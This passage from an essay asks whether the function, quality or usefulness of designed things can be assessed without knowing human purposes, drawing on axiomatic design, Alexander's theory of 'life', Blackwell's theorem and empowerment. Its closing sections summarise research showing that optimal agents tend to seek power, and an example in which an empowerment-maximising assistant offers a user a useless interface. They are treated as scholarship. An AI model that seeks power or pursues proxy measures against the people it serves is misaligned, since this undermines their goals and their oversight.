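Condition C rules out the matchstick spacecraft, since nobody could justify the belief that it will fly. The zipper's inventor can have both a plan and evidence for it, so the first working zipper can have a function without having ancestors. For Houkes and Vermaas, proper use means following a plan that society has institutionalised, usually because recognised designers made it. Opening a paint can with a screwdriver may work perfectly well, but it is an accidental use.

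Aspirin shows that an object's structure may not determine its function. People take an occasional high dose to relieve pain, or a low daily dose to prevent blood clots. On Houkes and Vermaas's account, these are two use plans with different goals, so the same tablet can be a painkiller or a blood thinner. A chemist who knew everything about the molecule could predict both effects, but would need to know why the patient took the tablet to say whether it had worked.

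De Ridder changes condition I to allow for malfunction. In his example, a practical joker has secretly removed the microphone from a phone. The owner is still justified in believing that the phone can carry his voice, so he can still ascribe that function to it. Once he discovers the joke, he no longer believes this and condition I fails, even though the phone is obviously still for making calls. The revised condition requires only that the owner believe that the phone can, *or should be able to*, carry his voice. What it should be able to do depends partly on what its designers told people about it.

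In *Of marigold beer* (2003), Preston replied to an earlier version of the ICE theory, arguing that intentional theories of this kind fail the first of Vermaas and Houkes's own tests, which is to separate proper from accidental functions. Artiga prefers a different combination, in which an effect is a clear case of an artefact's function if it is both a reason people have reproduced that type of thing and something an agent in control intends. On either account, an investigator would need to know about people as well as physics, and on the ICE theory this would include their goals, their beliefs and what they told one another.

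### How a thing works and what it is for

Engineers usually say that an artefact has its function because of its physical and chemical structure, without mentioning anyone's plans or testimony. In *The physical connection* (2006), Vermaas finds that the ICE theory can accommodate this for components but not for whole artefacts. Engineers can work out what a component is for from the structure of the artefact that contains it, but to say what the whole artefact is for, they have to consider how people use it and for what goals.

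This result helps human-blind systems more than the aspirin case would suggest, because most engineering work concerns components. Someone would still have to say what the whole machine must do, but a system could then find functions for thousands of its parts without any further information about people.

De Ridder discusses a related argument by the philosopher Peter Kroes about Newcomen's steam engine, which drove water pumps. Steam fills a cylinder, cold water condenses it, and atmospheric pressure pushes the piston into the partial vacuum, moving a large beam. Kroes points out that this description implies that the engine *can* drive a pump, but not that driving pumps is its function. He suggests filling the gap with a rule of action: to drive a pump, use a Newcomen engine. De Ridder replies that similar rules are just as easy to derive for other uses. If the engine can tear things apart,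 someone who wants things torn apart has a reason to use it. An electric guitar can play a tune or smash a loudspeaker, and its physics doesn't determine which of these is its function.

De Ridder concludes that Kroes has conflated two different tasks. One is explaining how a thing does something, which requires studying the thing itself, because its capacities are intrinsic to it. The other is explaining why one of those capacities is its proper function, which requires looking at its surroundings, including its history, users and designers. The tasks overlap, since evidence that a thing can do something is part of the case for saying that it is meant to do it, and a pencil can't function as a laptop whatever anyone intends.

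A system with no information about human purposes could still do a good deal of useful work. Given a dodecahedron, it could rule out most of the uses people might want it for and predict how well the object would serve the rest. A very specialised machine might do so few things better than any simpler device that the system could make a good guess at its function. But that guess would assume that somebody built the machine to get something they wanted and made it no more complex than necessary.

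Even a complete list of an object's capacities would not include a standard of success. De Ridder imagines owning a car that regularly sends a child to sleep. If the car won't start, the owner can call it broken and may have a legal claim against the manufacturer. If the child stays awake, the owner may be surprised but has much less reason to blame the car. Likewise, a human-blind system could accurately predict how much water Newcomen's engine would raise in an hour and how quickly it would shake its building apart. But it could not classify the pumping as performance and the shaking as damage without the information that somebody wanted the water raised.

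## Can a theory of design score quality without users?

Newcomen's engine is also one of Suh's examples of poor design, for a formal reason. The engine performs its two functions, expanding steam and condensing it, in the same cylinder, so each fresh charge of steam has to reheat metal that cold water has just chilled. In 1769 James Watt moved the condensing to a separate vessel, so the two functions no longer interfered with each other.

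With his theory of axiomatic design, Suh tries to turn judgments like this into mathematics. He hopes that the theory will help ordinary engineers find such improvements quickly, and that research on design may eventually produce a "thinking design machine". If the mathematics needed only the design as input, it would be a serious counterexample to step 1 of the objection, the claim that design quality is relative to a purpose.

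### Two axioms

Suh describes a design with two lists. The functional requirements (FRs) are what the thing must do, and the design parameters (DPs) are the physical features the designer chooses to make it do them. With two of each, the design equations are:

*FR₁ = A₁₁ · DP₁ + A₁₂ · DP₂*

*FR₂ = A₂₁ · DP₁ + A₂₂ · DP₂*

The four As form the design matrix. Each one measures how much a function changes when the designer changes one parameter and holds the other fixed. If A₁₂ and A₂₁ are both zero, each parameter controls one function, and Suh calls the design uncoupled. If only one of them is zero, the design is decoupled, and the designer can still meet both requirements by setting the parameters in the right order. If neither is zero, the design is coupled, and adjusting either parameter to meet one requirement disturbs the other.

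Suh's first axiom, the independence axiom, is to keep the functional requirements independent, which rules out coupled designs. Under the second, the information axiom, the best remaining design is the one most likely to meet its requirements.

Following the first axiom can bring benefits. Many refrigerators use a single fan for both the freezer and the chilled compartment, so they can't control the two temperatures separately. Suh reports that a model with a second fan cooled 100 grams of water from 25 to 10 °C in 37 minutes, compared with 58 minutes in a conventional refrigerator. But interactions may not always be bad. In *Requirements Driven Systems Design*, a lecture at MIT, Van Eikema Hommes (2010) asks whether the axioms are too good to be true, since interactions also make a system great.

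Suh arrived at the axioms by asking what good designs had in common, so the evidence included people's judgments about which designs were good. That origin doesn't make the axioms depend on human purposes. Thermodynamics, as Suh points out, grew out of attempts to explain good steam engines, and a physicist can now calculate an engine's entropy without knowing what anyone wants from it. The axioms would be purpose-free in the same way if a designer could apply them without considering anyone's purposes.

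### One tap and two sets of requirements

The usual classroom example is a tap that has to control total flow and temperature with separate valves for hot and cold water. Suppose the hot water arrives at 60 °C and the cold at 10 °C, and each valve lets through 3 litres a minute, giving 6 litres a minute at 35 °C. If the user opens the hot valve to 4 litres a minute, the flow rises to 7 litres a minute and the temperature to 38.6 °C. Opening the cold valve further also changes both, so the tap is coupled. An ideal lever tap is uncoupled, because lifting the lever changes only the flow and moving it sideways changes only the temperature.

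Now suppose the user wants hot water for washing up and cold water for drinking. The requirements are then to control the hot flow and the cold flow, and each valve controls exactly one of them. The table shows how both taps behave under both sets of requirements.

| | Open the hot valve | Open the cold valve | Lift the lever | Move the lever towards hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total flow | Rises | Rises | Rises | No change |
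| Temperature | Rises | Falls | No change | Rises |
| Hot flow | Rises | No change | Rises | Rises |
| Cold flow | No change | Rises | Rises | Falls |

If the requirements are total flow and temperature, the lever tap satisfies the independence axiom and the two-valve tap violates it. If the requirements are instead hot flow and cold flow, the ranking reverses, even though neither tap has changed.

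Suh anticipates part of this problem. He says that a design matrix can always be transformed mathematically so that it looks uncoupled, but the transformed quantities may have no physical significance. That would be a good reason to reject a contrived requirement such as "flow plus three times the temperature", but not to reject hot flow and cold flow, which a plumber can easily measure. The only reason to prefer total flow and temperature is that most people at a washbasin want to control them.

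A user's purpose can even change the number of requirements. Foley, Puik and Cochran (2017), in *The Faucet Reloaded*, point out that most people don't want a precise flow, only enough water. Temperature is then the only requirement, so it can't be coupled to another, and people meet it by opening one valve far enough and then adjusting the other. Traditional English bathrooms have separate hot and cold taps because people used to mix the water in a bowl. Foley also asks students to imagine a customer who needs to wash before performing heart surgery in the Amazon. An ordinary tap of either kind would probably be inadequate for that customer, who needs a way to sterilise things.

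Once somebody has chosen the requirements, whether a design is coupled is a matter of fact, and people can get it wrong. In *Complexity and Coupling*, Homay (2025) reports showing both taps to more than 100 software engineers and telling them the requirements were flow and temperature. Over 80% wrongly called the two-valve tap uncoupled. They may have been thinking about the parts, since replacing the hot valve doesn't require touching the cold one.

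The classroom example can be wrong too. Foley tested the lever tap in his kitchen in Iceland, where hot water arrives at about twice the pressure of cold. With the lever set to a medium temperature, the water averaged 30.5 °C at low flow and 41 °C at full flow, so this lever tap was coupled. A thermostatic mixer in his bathroom averaged between 44.4 and 44.8 °C at every flow he tried. A human-blind system could run tests like these and might well design a better mixer, but somebody would first have to tell it that the mixer should keep the temperature steady.

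### One tap and many scores

The information axiom gives each design a number. For each requirement there is a *design range*, the values that would be acceptable, and a *system range*, the values that the design actually delivers. Their overlap is the *common range*. If every value in the system range is equally likely, the design's probability of success is the common range divided by the system range, and its information content is:

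*I = log₂(system range / common range)*

Scores are measured in bits, and lower is better. A design that always succeeds scores 0 bits, one that succeeds half the time scores 1 bit, and one that never succeeds scores infinity.

Suppose a tap delivers water at any temperature from 30 to 50 °C, with every temperature equally likely. The system range is 20 degrees for every user, but the score depends on the user. One row of the table uses the range that Foley found comfortable for cleaning his hands.

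| What the user will accept | Common range | Information content |
|---|---|---|
| 36 to 40 °C | 4 degrees | log₂(20/4), about 2.3 bits |
| 33 to 41 °C (Foley) | 8 degrees | log₂(20/8), about 1.3 bits |
| 35 to 45 °C | 10 degrees | log₂(20/10), exactly 1 bit |
| 30 to 50 °C | 20 degrees | 0 bits |
| 55 to 60 °C | None | Infinite |

Spread alone cannot serve as a purpose-free measure of design quality, because consistency is not always good. A tap that ran at exactly 60 °C every time would have no spread, but it would never suit the user who needs 36 to 40 °C.

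Suh's own example is a professor choosing a town to live in. She has requirements for commuting time, schools, air quality and price, and Suh adds up the bits for all four. Town A scores infinity because its air is good on only 300 to 320 days a year, and she wants 340. After looking into the effects of air quality on health, she decides that 300 days would do. Town A's total falls to 3 bits, although its air is no cleaner than before. (Town B still wins, with 1.3 bits.)

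Suh considers it an advantage that this method needs no arbitrary weights for the requirements. But the professor still has to decide how much each requirement matters, and she expresses this through the ranges. Suh says that if schools became more important to her, she could demand better ones.

A human-blind system could still use the theory, because most requirements in a complicated machine don't come directly from customers. Homay distinguishes essential requirements, which come from the customer's needs, from derived ones, which arise only after the designer has chosen a solution. For example, people want to preserve food for a long time. Once a designer has chosen a freezer, it needs an even temperature and controlled humidity. A human-blind system could work out thousands of derived requirements like these and score its designs against them.

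The essential requirements are harder to obtain. Homay argues that different designers who start from the same needs and constraints should reach the same requirements. The design theorist Ang Liu, whom Homay criticises, thinks designers with different backgrounds could treat cancer as a problem for biology, drug design or public health. In both views, the designer starts from what people need. Homay also cites Suh's theorem that no lower-level decision can correct a mistake in the first requirements.

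### Alexander's search for an objective quality

The architect Christopher Alexander initially held a position close to Suh's but later moved far from it. His book *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964) defines design as an effort to fit a form to its context. The online review *Notes on “Notes on the Synthesis of Form”* quotes his explanation that "the context defines the problem". Fit is a relation between form and context, and a building's context includes the people who will use it.

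Alexander's main example was an Indian village of 600 people. He listed 141 requirements, such as protecting crops from insects and making the best use of fertile land, and recorded which of them interacted. He then divided them into groups that he could solve separately and combine into a plan. According to *Synthesis of Form*, a description of the book on the Pattern Language website, a form reached this way will be "non-arbitrary, and correct".

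The method has a serious flaw, as Steadman first argued in *The Evolution of Designs* (1979). A designer needs a fairly clear idea of a form to imagine how it might misfit its context, so they can't list the possible misfits before they have any idea of the solution. By 1971 Alexander had given up on "design methods", the field his book had helped to found, and advised people to "forget the whole thing". Gabriel (2023), in an essay also called *Notes on “Notes on the Synthesis of Form”*, describes him moving from formal design to a more intuitive, almost spiritual process.

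That process led to *The Nature of Order* (2002–2005), four volumes in which Alexander argues that some structures objectively have more "life" than others. He identifies fifteen geometric properties that recur in structures with more life, including levels of scale, thick boundaries, local symmetries and roughness. Bin Jiang, a geographer who has tried to make the idea computable, considers living structure independent of any style or culture. *Living Structure Down to Earth and Up to Heaven* (2019) compares this underlying order to temperature, and beauty to the feeling of warmth. If this is right, part of a building's quality is in the building itself and doesn't depend on what anyone wants from it.

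Alexander supported his theory partly by asking people to compare buildings and objects. In 1992 he showed 110 architecture students at Berkeley a slum house in Bangkok and a postmodern octagonal tower, and asked which had more life. The slum house got 89 votes and the tower got none. At a 1985 conference he asked 100 people whether a steel stool or a blue wooden bench better reflected their sense of self, and only one chose the stool.

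These results are striking, but they come from two pairs of objects that Alexander picked himself. They also show only that people agree, and people could agree about a quality that depends on them. Nearly everyone finds sugar sweet, but sweetness depends on having tongues like ours. The comparison with temperature would be more convincing if "life" had effects on something other than people, as heat does when it expands the mercury in a thermometer.

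Jiang's formula for the degree of life is much closer to a thermometer. Jiang and de Rijke (2023), in *Living Images*, define it as:

*L = S × H*

S is the number of substructures in an image, and H is the number of levels in their hierarchy. *Recursive Segmentation Living Image* (2023), which uses an AI model to divide up images, gives the example of a carpet with four levels that contain 1, 2, 8 and 32 substructures. S is 43 and H is 4, so L is 43 × 4, or 172.

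This measure is purpose-free, since its inputs don't include a user, but it depends on what one counts. Jiang and de Rijke compare a drawing of four squares with a drawing of four octagons. The squares score 8 if one counts squares and 32 if one counts sides, while the octagons score 12 or 96. The octagons score higher if one counts both drawings in the same way. Software can enforce a consistent rule, for instance by separating the pixels that are darker than average from the lighter ones. But a consistent rule doesn't guarantee that the score measures quality. A house with a highly varied façade could have a very high L even if its staircase stopped short of the upper floor.

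In *Beautimeter*, Jiang (2024) instead asked a version of ChatGPT to rate images on Alexander's fifteen properties. In 41 of 46 pairs of images from *The Nature of Order*, it gave the higher score to the image that Alexander had judged to have more life. Guessing would have matched him in about 23. This is good evidence that the program can reproduce Alexander's judgments, but weaker evidence that those judgments are correct, because Alexander chose the pairs and supplied the answers. The program is also far from independent of human judgment, because it learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which may well have included discussions of Alexander's ideas, and the prompt mentions him by name.

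One of the five disagreements concerned a dark, tunnel-like space that Alexander preferred to a sunny outdoor scene. Jiang suspects that either Alexander or the program made a mistake, but doesn't know which. Jiang has no test for a degree of life that is equivalent to checking two thermometers against boiling water when they give different readings.

Jiang has since become more cautious. In *Living Structure + AI*, Jiang (2026) reports that both scores rose in all four campus renovations that students carried out. But Jiang adds that agreement between the two scores is only a check on consistency, since both derive from the same fifteen properties. Jiang also says that a modernist building's low L is not a judgment of its overall merit, that tastes vary with culture and training, and that "the final word belongs to human perception".

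Given that last concession, Jiang's work is no longer an objection to step 1, but it may still help human-blind systems. Jiang reports that the scores tend to agree with public preference. If L reliably predicts which façades people like, a system could use it as a proxy and draw attractive façades without representing the people who like them.

### Requirements in industry

The best-known definitions of quality in manufacturing treat the user differently. Joseph Juran, an engineer who helped shape modern quality management, defined quality as fitness for use. Philip Crosby, in *Quality Is Free* (1979), defined it as conformance to requirements. By Crosby's definition, a cheap car that meets all its requirements is as much a quality car as a Cadillac that meets all of its own.

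Crosby's definition suits a human-blind system better, since an inspector with a gauge can apply it without meeting a single customer. But someone has to write the requirements, and a product can conform to them without being any use. Foley and colleagues quote a Massachusetts plumbing rule under which a shower valve must limit the water to 44.4 °C. A valve that delivered only cold water would never break that limit, but few people would want to shower under it. (Software can fail in a similar way, by passing its tests and still not satisfying the people who review it.)

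The 2015 edition of the international standard ISO 9000 defines quality as the degree to which an object's inherent characteristics fulfil requirements. It defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory. Quality in this sense depends on both the object's own characteristics and the needs and expectations of people and organisations.

The words "generally implied" matter most for a human-blind system. They cover expectations that customers never think to mention, such as being able to take a warm shower. Including these expectations makes the definition more faithful to what people mean by quality, but harder for such a system to apply, because someone who knows what customers take for granted would first have to write it all down.

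### Efficiency, strength and modularity

Engineers also praise designs for qualities that don't seem to involve users, such as efficiency, strength for weight and modularity. If these qualities were always good and could be defined without reference to a purpose, a human-blind system could pursue them without being given one.

Efficiency is the useful output of a process divided by its total input. An incandescent bulb turns only a few percent of its electricity into visible light, so it is a very inefficient lamp. A farmer who hangs the same bulb over newly hatched chicks wants the heat, and as a heater it is close to 100% efficient. Physics determines how much of each kind of energy comes out, but not which kind to count as useful. Even "visible" refers to the human eye, though a system could treat it as a range of wavelengths.

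Strength for weight can be measured without reference to purpose. A laboratory can pull on a sample until it breaks and divide the breaking stress by the density, without knowing what anyone plans to build. But a higher figure isn't always better. Ballast, for example, should be heavy. Suh mentions that an aluminium drinks can has about twelve functional requirements, including containing the pressure and giving easy access to the drink. The lid therefore has to be strong enough to hold the pressure but weak enough to open easily.

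A system is modular to the extent that its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. One can calculate modularity from a chart of which parts affect which. Van Eikema Hommes describes a control program with 117 modules and 1,423 pairwise interactions, and compares several ways of scoring the modularity of such systems. None of those scores requires information about what the software is for.

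The benefits of modularity go mainly to the people who build, repair and modify things. In another of Van Eikema Hommes's examples, engineers had divided a car door into sheet metal, moving glass and electrics, and needed meetings of more than 50 people to settle how the parts fitted together. Charting the interactions suggested a different division, with separate groups for the frame, the glass and its track, the mechanism that moves the glass, and the electrical packaging.

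The drinks can is at the other extreme, with three pieces of metal performing a dozen functions. Suh recommends combining features in a single part whenever the functions stay independent, and people don't need to replace individual parts of a can. A more modular can would be easier to repair, but it would probably cost more and leak. Modularity is useful in so many machines because nearly all their owners expect to fix or change something later.

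## Can "useful" mean useful for almost any purpose?

String, money and electricity help with an even wider range of goals than ease of repair does. Perhaps, then, one could define a useful thing as one that helps with most of the goals that anybody or anything could have. A human-blind system could apply this definition without knowing which of those goals people actually have, so this definition is probably the best hope for anyone who wants to reject step 1 of the objection.

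### Why counting every purpose fails

Suppose there are three designs, A, B and C, and a purpose is defined only by which of them are acceptable. Each design is either acceptable or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible purposes.

| Purpose | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | No | Yes | No |
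| 7 | No | No | Yes |
| 8 | No | No | No |

Each design is acceptable under exactly four purposes, so all three are equally useful if every purpose counts equally. The tie remains with more designs, because n designs give 2ⁿ purposes and each design is acceptable under half of them. Scoring the designs out of ten doesn't break the tie either, because for every purpose under which A scores nine and B scores two, there is another under which A scores two and B scores nine.

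The tie arises because the list contains a purpose for every pattern of marks. Each purpose that requires a bridge to stand is matched by one that requires it to collapse. Hardly anyone wants bridges to collapse, but leaving such purposes out for that reason relies on information about what people want.

### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a related result about search algorithms, which are procedures for finding good candidates by testing them one at a time. They assume a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A problem *f* gives every candidate a score, and an algorithm *a* chooses the next untested candidate on the basis of the scores so far. If *d* is the sequence of scores from *m* tests, then for any two algorithms:

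*Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)*, summing over all possible problems *f*

Any measure of success that depends only on *d* therefore has the same average for both algorithms. Suppose, for example, that one engineer testing the three designs tries A and then B. Another starts with C, then tries B if C was acceptable and A if it wasn't. Each finds an acceptable design within two tests under six of the eight purposes.

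This doesn't mean that all algorithms are equally good in practice. Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all algorithms have the same average performance over a set of problems if and only if the problems are equally likely and the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another problem in the set. For example, the three purposes that accept exactly one design form a closed set. If we remove the purpose that accepts only C, the set is no longer closed. An engineer who tests A and B then always succeeds within two tests, while one who starts with C does so half the time.

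Few sets of purposes are closed under permutation. The eight purposes in the table form 255 non-empty sets, and only 15 of those are closed. Igel and Toussaint report that the proportion is negligible in general, and that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) argues that the important point is that an algorithm performs well only to the extent that it fits the distribution of problems it has to solve. He denies that the theorems recommend treating all problems as equally likely. Wolpert and Macready had already pointed out that structure in this distribution helps only if the designer knows what the structure is and builds it into the algorithm.

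A system with no information about humans would still capture a great deal of relevant structure. It might capture, for instance, that two beams of almost the same thickness bend by almost the same amount. This would help it predict how a design behaves, but not which purposes are common.

### Counting kinds of purpose

Purposes are also hard to count because it is unclear when two of them are different. Cutting bread on Monday and cutting bread on Tuesday could be two goals or one. If they are two, a bread knife might help with as many goals as a ball of string does. Grouping similar purposes and counting the groups would require a way to judge similarity. But the ugly duckling theorem, which the physicist Satosi Watanabe derived in 1969, implies that any two purposes are as similar as any other two unless some properties count more than others.

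The theorem assumes a finite number of distinguishable objects and treats every possible class of them as a property. With n objects there are 2ⁿ classes, and for any two objects, exactly half of these classes contain both or neither. In the table above, any two of A, B and C get the same mark under four of the eight purposes. So if every property counts equally, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) traces this to our choice of language and compares it to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", which describes green things examined before a certain date and blue things not examined by then.

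The same is true of purposes. Unless some properties matter more than others, cutting bread is no more like cutting cake than like ringing a bell. A human-blind system could reasonably give more importance to physical properties and group goals by the forces and materials they involve. That would put cutting bread and cutting cake together. But it would also produce an enormous number of groups that contain no goal anyone has ever had, and each would count as much as eating or keeping warm.

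### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell found a way to compare sources of information that works for every purpose without averaging. One source is better than another if adding noise to the first produces the second.

Suppose that half of a foundry's castings are sound and half have a hidden crack. A good scanner gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever kind of casting it is. Now suppose that someone flips each answer with probability 0.25. The final answer is right if the scanner was right and nobody flipped it, or if the scanner was wrong and somebody did:

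*0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7*

The good scanner has become a poor scanner that is right 70% of the time. Statisticians call the poor scanner a *garbling* of the good one. In general, if σ(d | s) is the probability that a source gives the signal d in state s, then another source σ′ is a garbling of it if and only if

*σ′(d′ | s) = Σ κ(d, d′) σ(d | s)*, summing over all signals d

where κ(d, d′) is the probability of replacing the signal d with d′. These probabilities add up to 1 for each d and mustn't depend on the state.

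According to Blackwell's theorem, σ′ is a garbling of σ if and only if every decision maker would find σ at least as valuable as σ′. This holds for any prior beliefs and any losses (*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Blackwell proved it for cases with two states, like the castings, in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credits Sherman and Stein with extending the equivalence to all experiments with finitely many outcomes, and then removes that restriction.

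One direction of the theorem is easy to see. The owner of the good scanner could flip a quarter of its answers at random and then do whatever the owner of the poor scanner would do, so the good scanner can't be worse. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the harder direction by showing that if σ′ is not a garbling of σ, then σ′ is strictly better for at least one decision.

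This is a real, though limited, success for the idea of usefulness without particular purposes. Anyone can check for garbling from the error rates alone, without specifying a purpose, and the resulting ranking holds for every decision maker, whatever their purposes. The computer science paper *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) describes the ranking as one of "global usefulness". The ranking also holds for people who only want accurate beliefs. Pruss (2025) shows that comparing experiments by how much they improve accuracy, under every reasonable way of scoring it, leads back to Blackwell's work.

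The counting argument does not apply to the theorem because people can choose how to respond to information. Someone who wants a bridge to collapse also benefits from knowing where it is weak. People can ignore any information that is no use to them.

### Tests that cannot be ranked

The foundry could also use one of two simpler tests. In the ring test, a worker strikes the casting with a hammer. Half of the sound castings ring clearly and no cracked casting does, so a clear ring proves the casting is sound. In the dye test, a worker coats the casting with dye. The dye reveals the crack in half of the cracked castings and never marks a sound one, so a mark proves the casting is cracked.

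Suppose the foundry must sell or scrap each casting. Selling a cracked one costs $500 in compensation, and scrapping any casting means paying to replace it. The table shows the average saving per casting from each test, compared with making the cheaper choice without a test.

| | Replacement costs $25 | Replacement costs $100 | Replacement costs $250 | Replacement costs $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
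| Good scanner (90%) | $0 | $25 | $100 | $25 |
| Poor scanner (70%) | $0 | $0 | $50 | $0 |
| Ring test | $6.25 | $25 | $62.50 | $0 |
| Dye test | $0 | $0 | $62.50 | $25 |

Without a test, the foundry scraps all the castings that cost $100 to replace, because selling one would cost $250 on average. With the good scanner, it can sell the half that pass. One in ten of these is cracked, so selling them costs $50 each on average, and the average cost per casting falls from $100 to $75. With the poor scanner, three in ten of the castings that pass are cracked. Selling them would cost $150 each on average, so the foundry still scraps everything and the scanner saves nothing.

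The good scanner is never worse than the poor one, as the theorem requires. But whether the ring test or the dye test is more useful depends on the decision, since the ring test is better when castings are cheap to replace and the dye test is better when they are expensive. Neither test is a garbling of the other, because adding noise to the ring test can't produce a signal that proves a casting is cracked.

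The good scanner is at least as useful as the ring test in the three right-hand columns. For castings that cost $25 to replace, the ring test is more useful, because only the certainty that a clear ring provides makes any of them worth selling. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) points out that the amount of information doesn't settle which test is more useful. The good scanner provides about 0.53 bits of information about each casting and the ring test only about 0.31, yet the ring test is more useful for the cheapest castings.

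An example in Blackwell's 1951 paper shows a practical use of the ranking. A statistician knows how common each of two characteristics is in a population, and wants to know whether they are independent or occur together at some other known rate. The statistician can sample from any of four groups: people with the first characteristic, people without it, people with the second, or people without the second. Blackwell proves that sampling from the smallest group is best and sampling from the largest is worst, whatever decision depends on the answer. The two groups in between usually can't be ranked against each other.

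Rankings are more fragile with more than two states. Blackwell gives an example with three states in which an arbitrarily small change in a test's probabilities can destroy the ranking.

Somebody also has to choose which states the comparison is about. The scanner is better than a coin toss for detecting cracks, but it may be no better for predicting whether a customer will like the casting's shape. The theorem also assumes that information has no cost and no side effects. A manager who would be liable for selling castings that a scanner had flagged might prefer a worse scanner.

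### Dominance among designs

Designers use a similar comparison called Pareto dominance. One design dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. If two lamps give the same light and last equally long, the one that uses less electricity dominates the other. Pareto dominance is closely related to one of the conditions that Blackwell proved equivalent to being more informative. Whatever losses someone can achieve with the less informative experiment, they can match or lower in every state with the more informative one.

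Checking for dominance could save people a lot of work. Given a list of respects in which to compare lamps, a human-blind system could generate a million lamps, discard all the dominated ones and present the rest. It could do this without information about how much anyone cares about brightness compared with running costs.

But somebody has to write the list, as with Suh's functional requirements, and say whether more or less of each item is better. For the farmer warming chicks, waste heat is an advantage, so once heat is on the list, the efficient lamp no longer dominates.

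Longer lists also rank fewer pairs of designs. Suppose two designs are equally likely to win in each respect, independently and without ties. The chance that one of them wins in every respect is 1 in 2 with two respects, 1 in 8 with four and 1 in 512 with ten. A list that covered everything anyone might care about would leave almost every pair of serious designs unranked.

Some designs come closer to Blackwell's case because they leave the user free to choose. A drill with adjustable speed can do anything an otherwise identical single-speed drill can. If the extra control adds no cost, weight or confusion, the adjustable drill is at least as useful for every purpose that involves a drill. This suggests measuring usefulness by how many options a thing provides.

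### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of this kind in *Empowerment* (2005). They noticed that many things animals and people seek, such as food, status and money, give them more options. Similarly, strategy in the board game Othello improved once players began to value mobility, the number of moves available to them.

An agent's *empowerment* is the largest amount of information that its actions can transmit to its own sensors:

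*𝔈 = max I(Aₜⁿ ; Sₜ₊ₙ)*, taking the maximum over all probability distributions of the actions

Here Aₜⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting at time t, Sₜ₊ₙ is the state of the sensors n steps later, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Without randomness, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes that the agent can bring about and tell apart. For example, suppose a robot on a grid can detect its position and either stay still or move one square in four directions. In the open it has five possible outcomes, which gives it about 2.3 bits of empowerment for one step. In a corner it has three, which gives it about 1.6 bits. If it is chained to the floor, it has one outcome and zero bits.

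The formula contains no goals, but its result depends on the agent's body. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, turning a page with the left hand has a different result from turning it with the right if the agent's sensors register the hands, but not if they register only which page is open. They also consider an animal living in complete darkness. Its eyes contribute nothing to its empowerment, so evolution guided by empowerment would tend to remove them. If the animal can produce a flash of light, however, the same process would tend to keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not flashing is "useful" in the ordinary sense.

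Later work makes these choices explicit. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a mathematical "sensor" that selects which parts of the future the agent tries to control. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as depending on how far ahead one looks, how finely one distinguishes outcomes and how much energy actions use.

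An agent can also have many options that are worthless to it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes an AI assistant that can offer a person one of two interfaces for three steps. A toggle board lets the person flip one of seven switches at each step, or none, but the switches do nothing the person could want. This gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. A helpful interface lets the person reach any of four goals at any of the three steps, or not at all, which gives 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore offer the toggle board, even though the person could not reach any of the four goals with it.

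They built this case to make empowerment fail, so they also tested 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal. There, empowerment had an average rank correlation of 0.58 with a measure of how reliably a person could reach each goal, which means the two measures put roughly four out of five pairs of situations in the same order. Empowerment may therefore be a reasonable proxy where most of the available outcomes matter to someone. But the environments excluded worthless outcomes, and the real world is full of them, such as the countless ways to arrange the grains in a bucket of sand.

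### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put goals back into the formula. They represent a goal as a reward function R, which gives a reward to every state of the world, and they define the POWER of a state s as:

*POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]*

V\* is the total reward that an agent starting in s could collect by acting optimally for the goal R. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent doesn't control where it starts, and the factor in front turns the total into an average. E is the average over a probability distribution D of goals.

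Suppose the rewards of different states are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of a single state. A junction from which the agent can move to any of n states, and stay there, has a POWER of n/(n + 1), the average value of the highest of n rewards. That is 2/3 for two states and 10/11 for ten.

These figures depend on D; as Turner and colleagues write, "POWER is sensitive to choice of distribution". If the only goal is to be in the dead end, the dead end has the highest possible POWER and a junction that doesn't lead to it has none. They look for a result that holds more widely by relabelling, or swapping which states get which rewards. If one state's options include a copy of another's, then for any distribution of goals, at least as many of its relabelled versions favour the state with more options as favour the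 other.

Someone who has only design A has an acceptable design for four of the eight purposes, while someone who can choose between B and C has one for six. Counting purposes equally ranks no single design above another, but it does favour having more designs to choose from. Turner and colleagues acknowledge, however, that some relabelled goals may be much more likely than others. If nearly everybody's purposes require A, then A alone is worth more than a choice between B and C.

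POWER also assumes that the agent acts optimally, so the cockpit of an airliner would count as a very useful place for a passenger with no training. Measuring what an object adds to a real person's options requires knowing that person's abilities, including their skills and knowledge.

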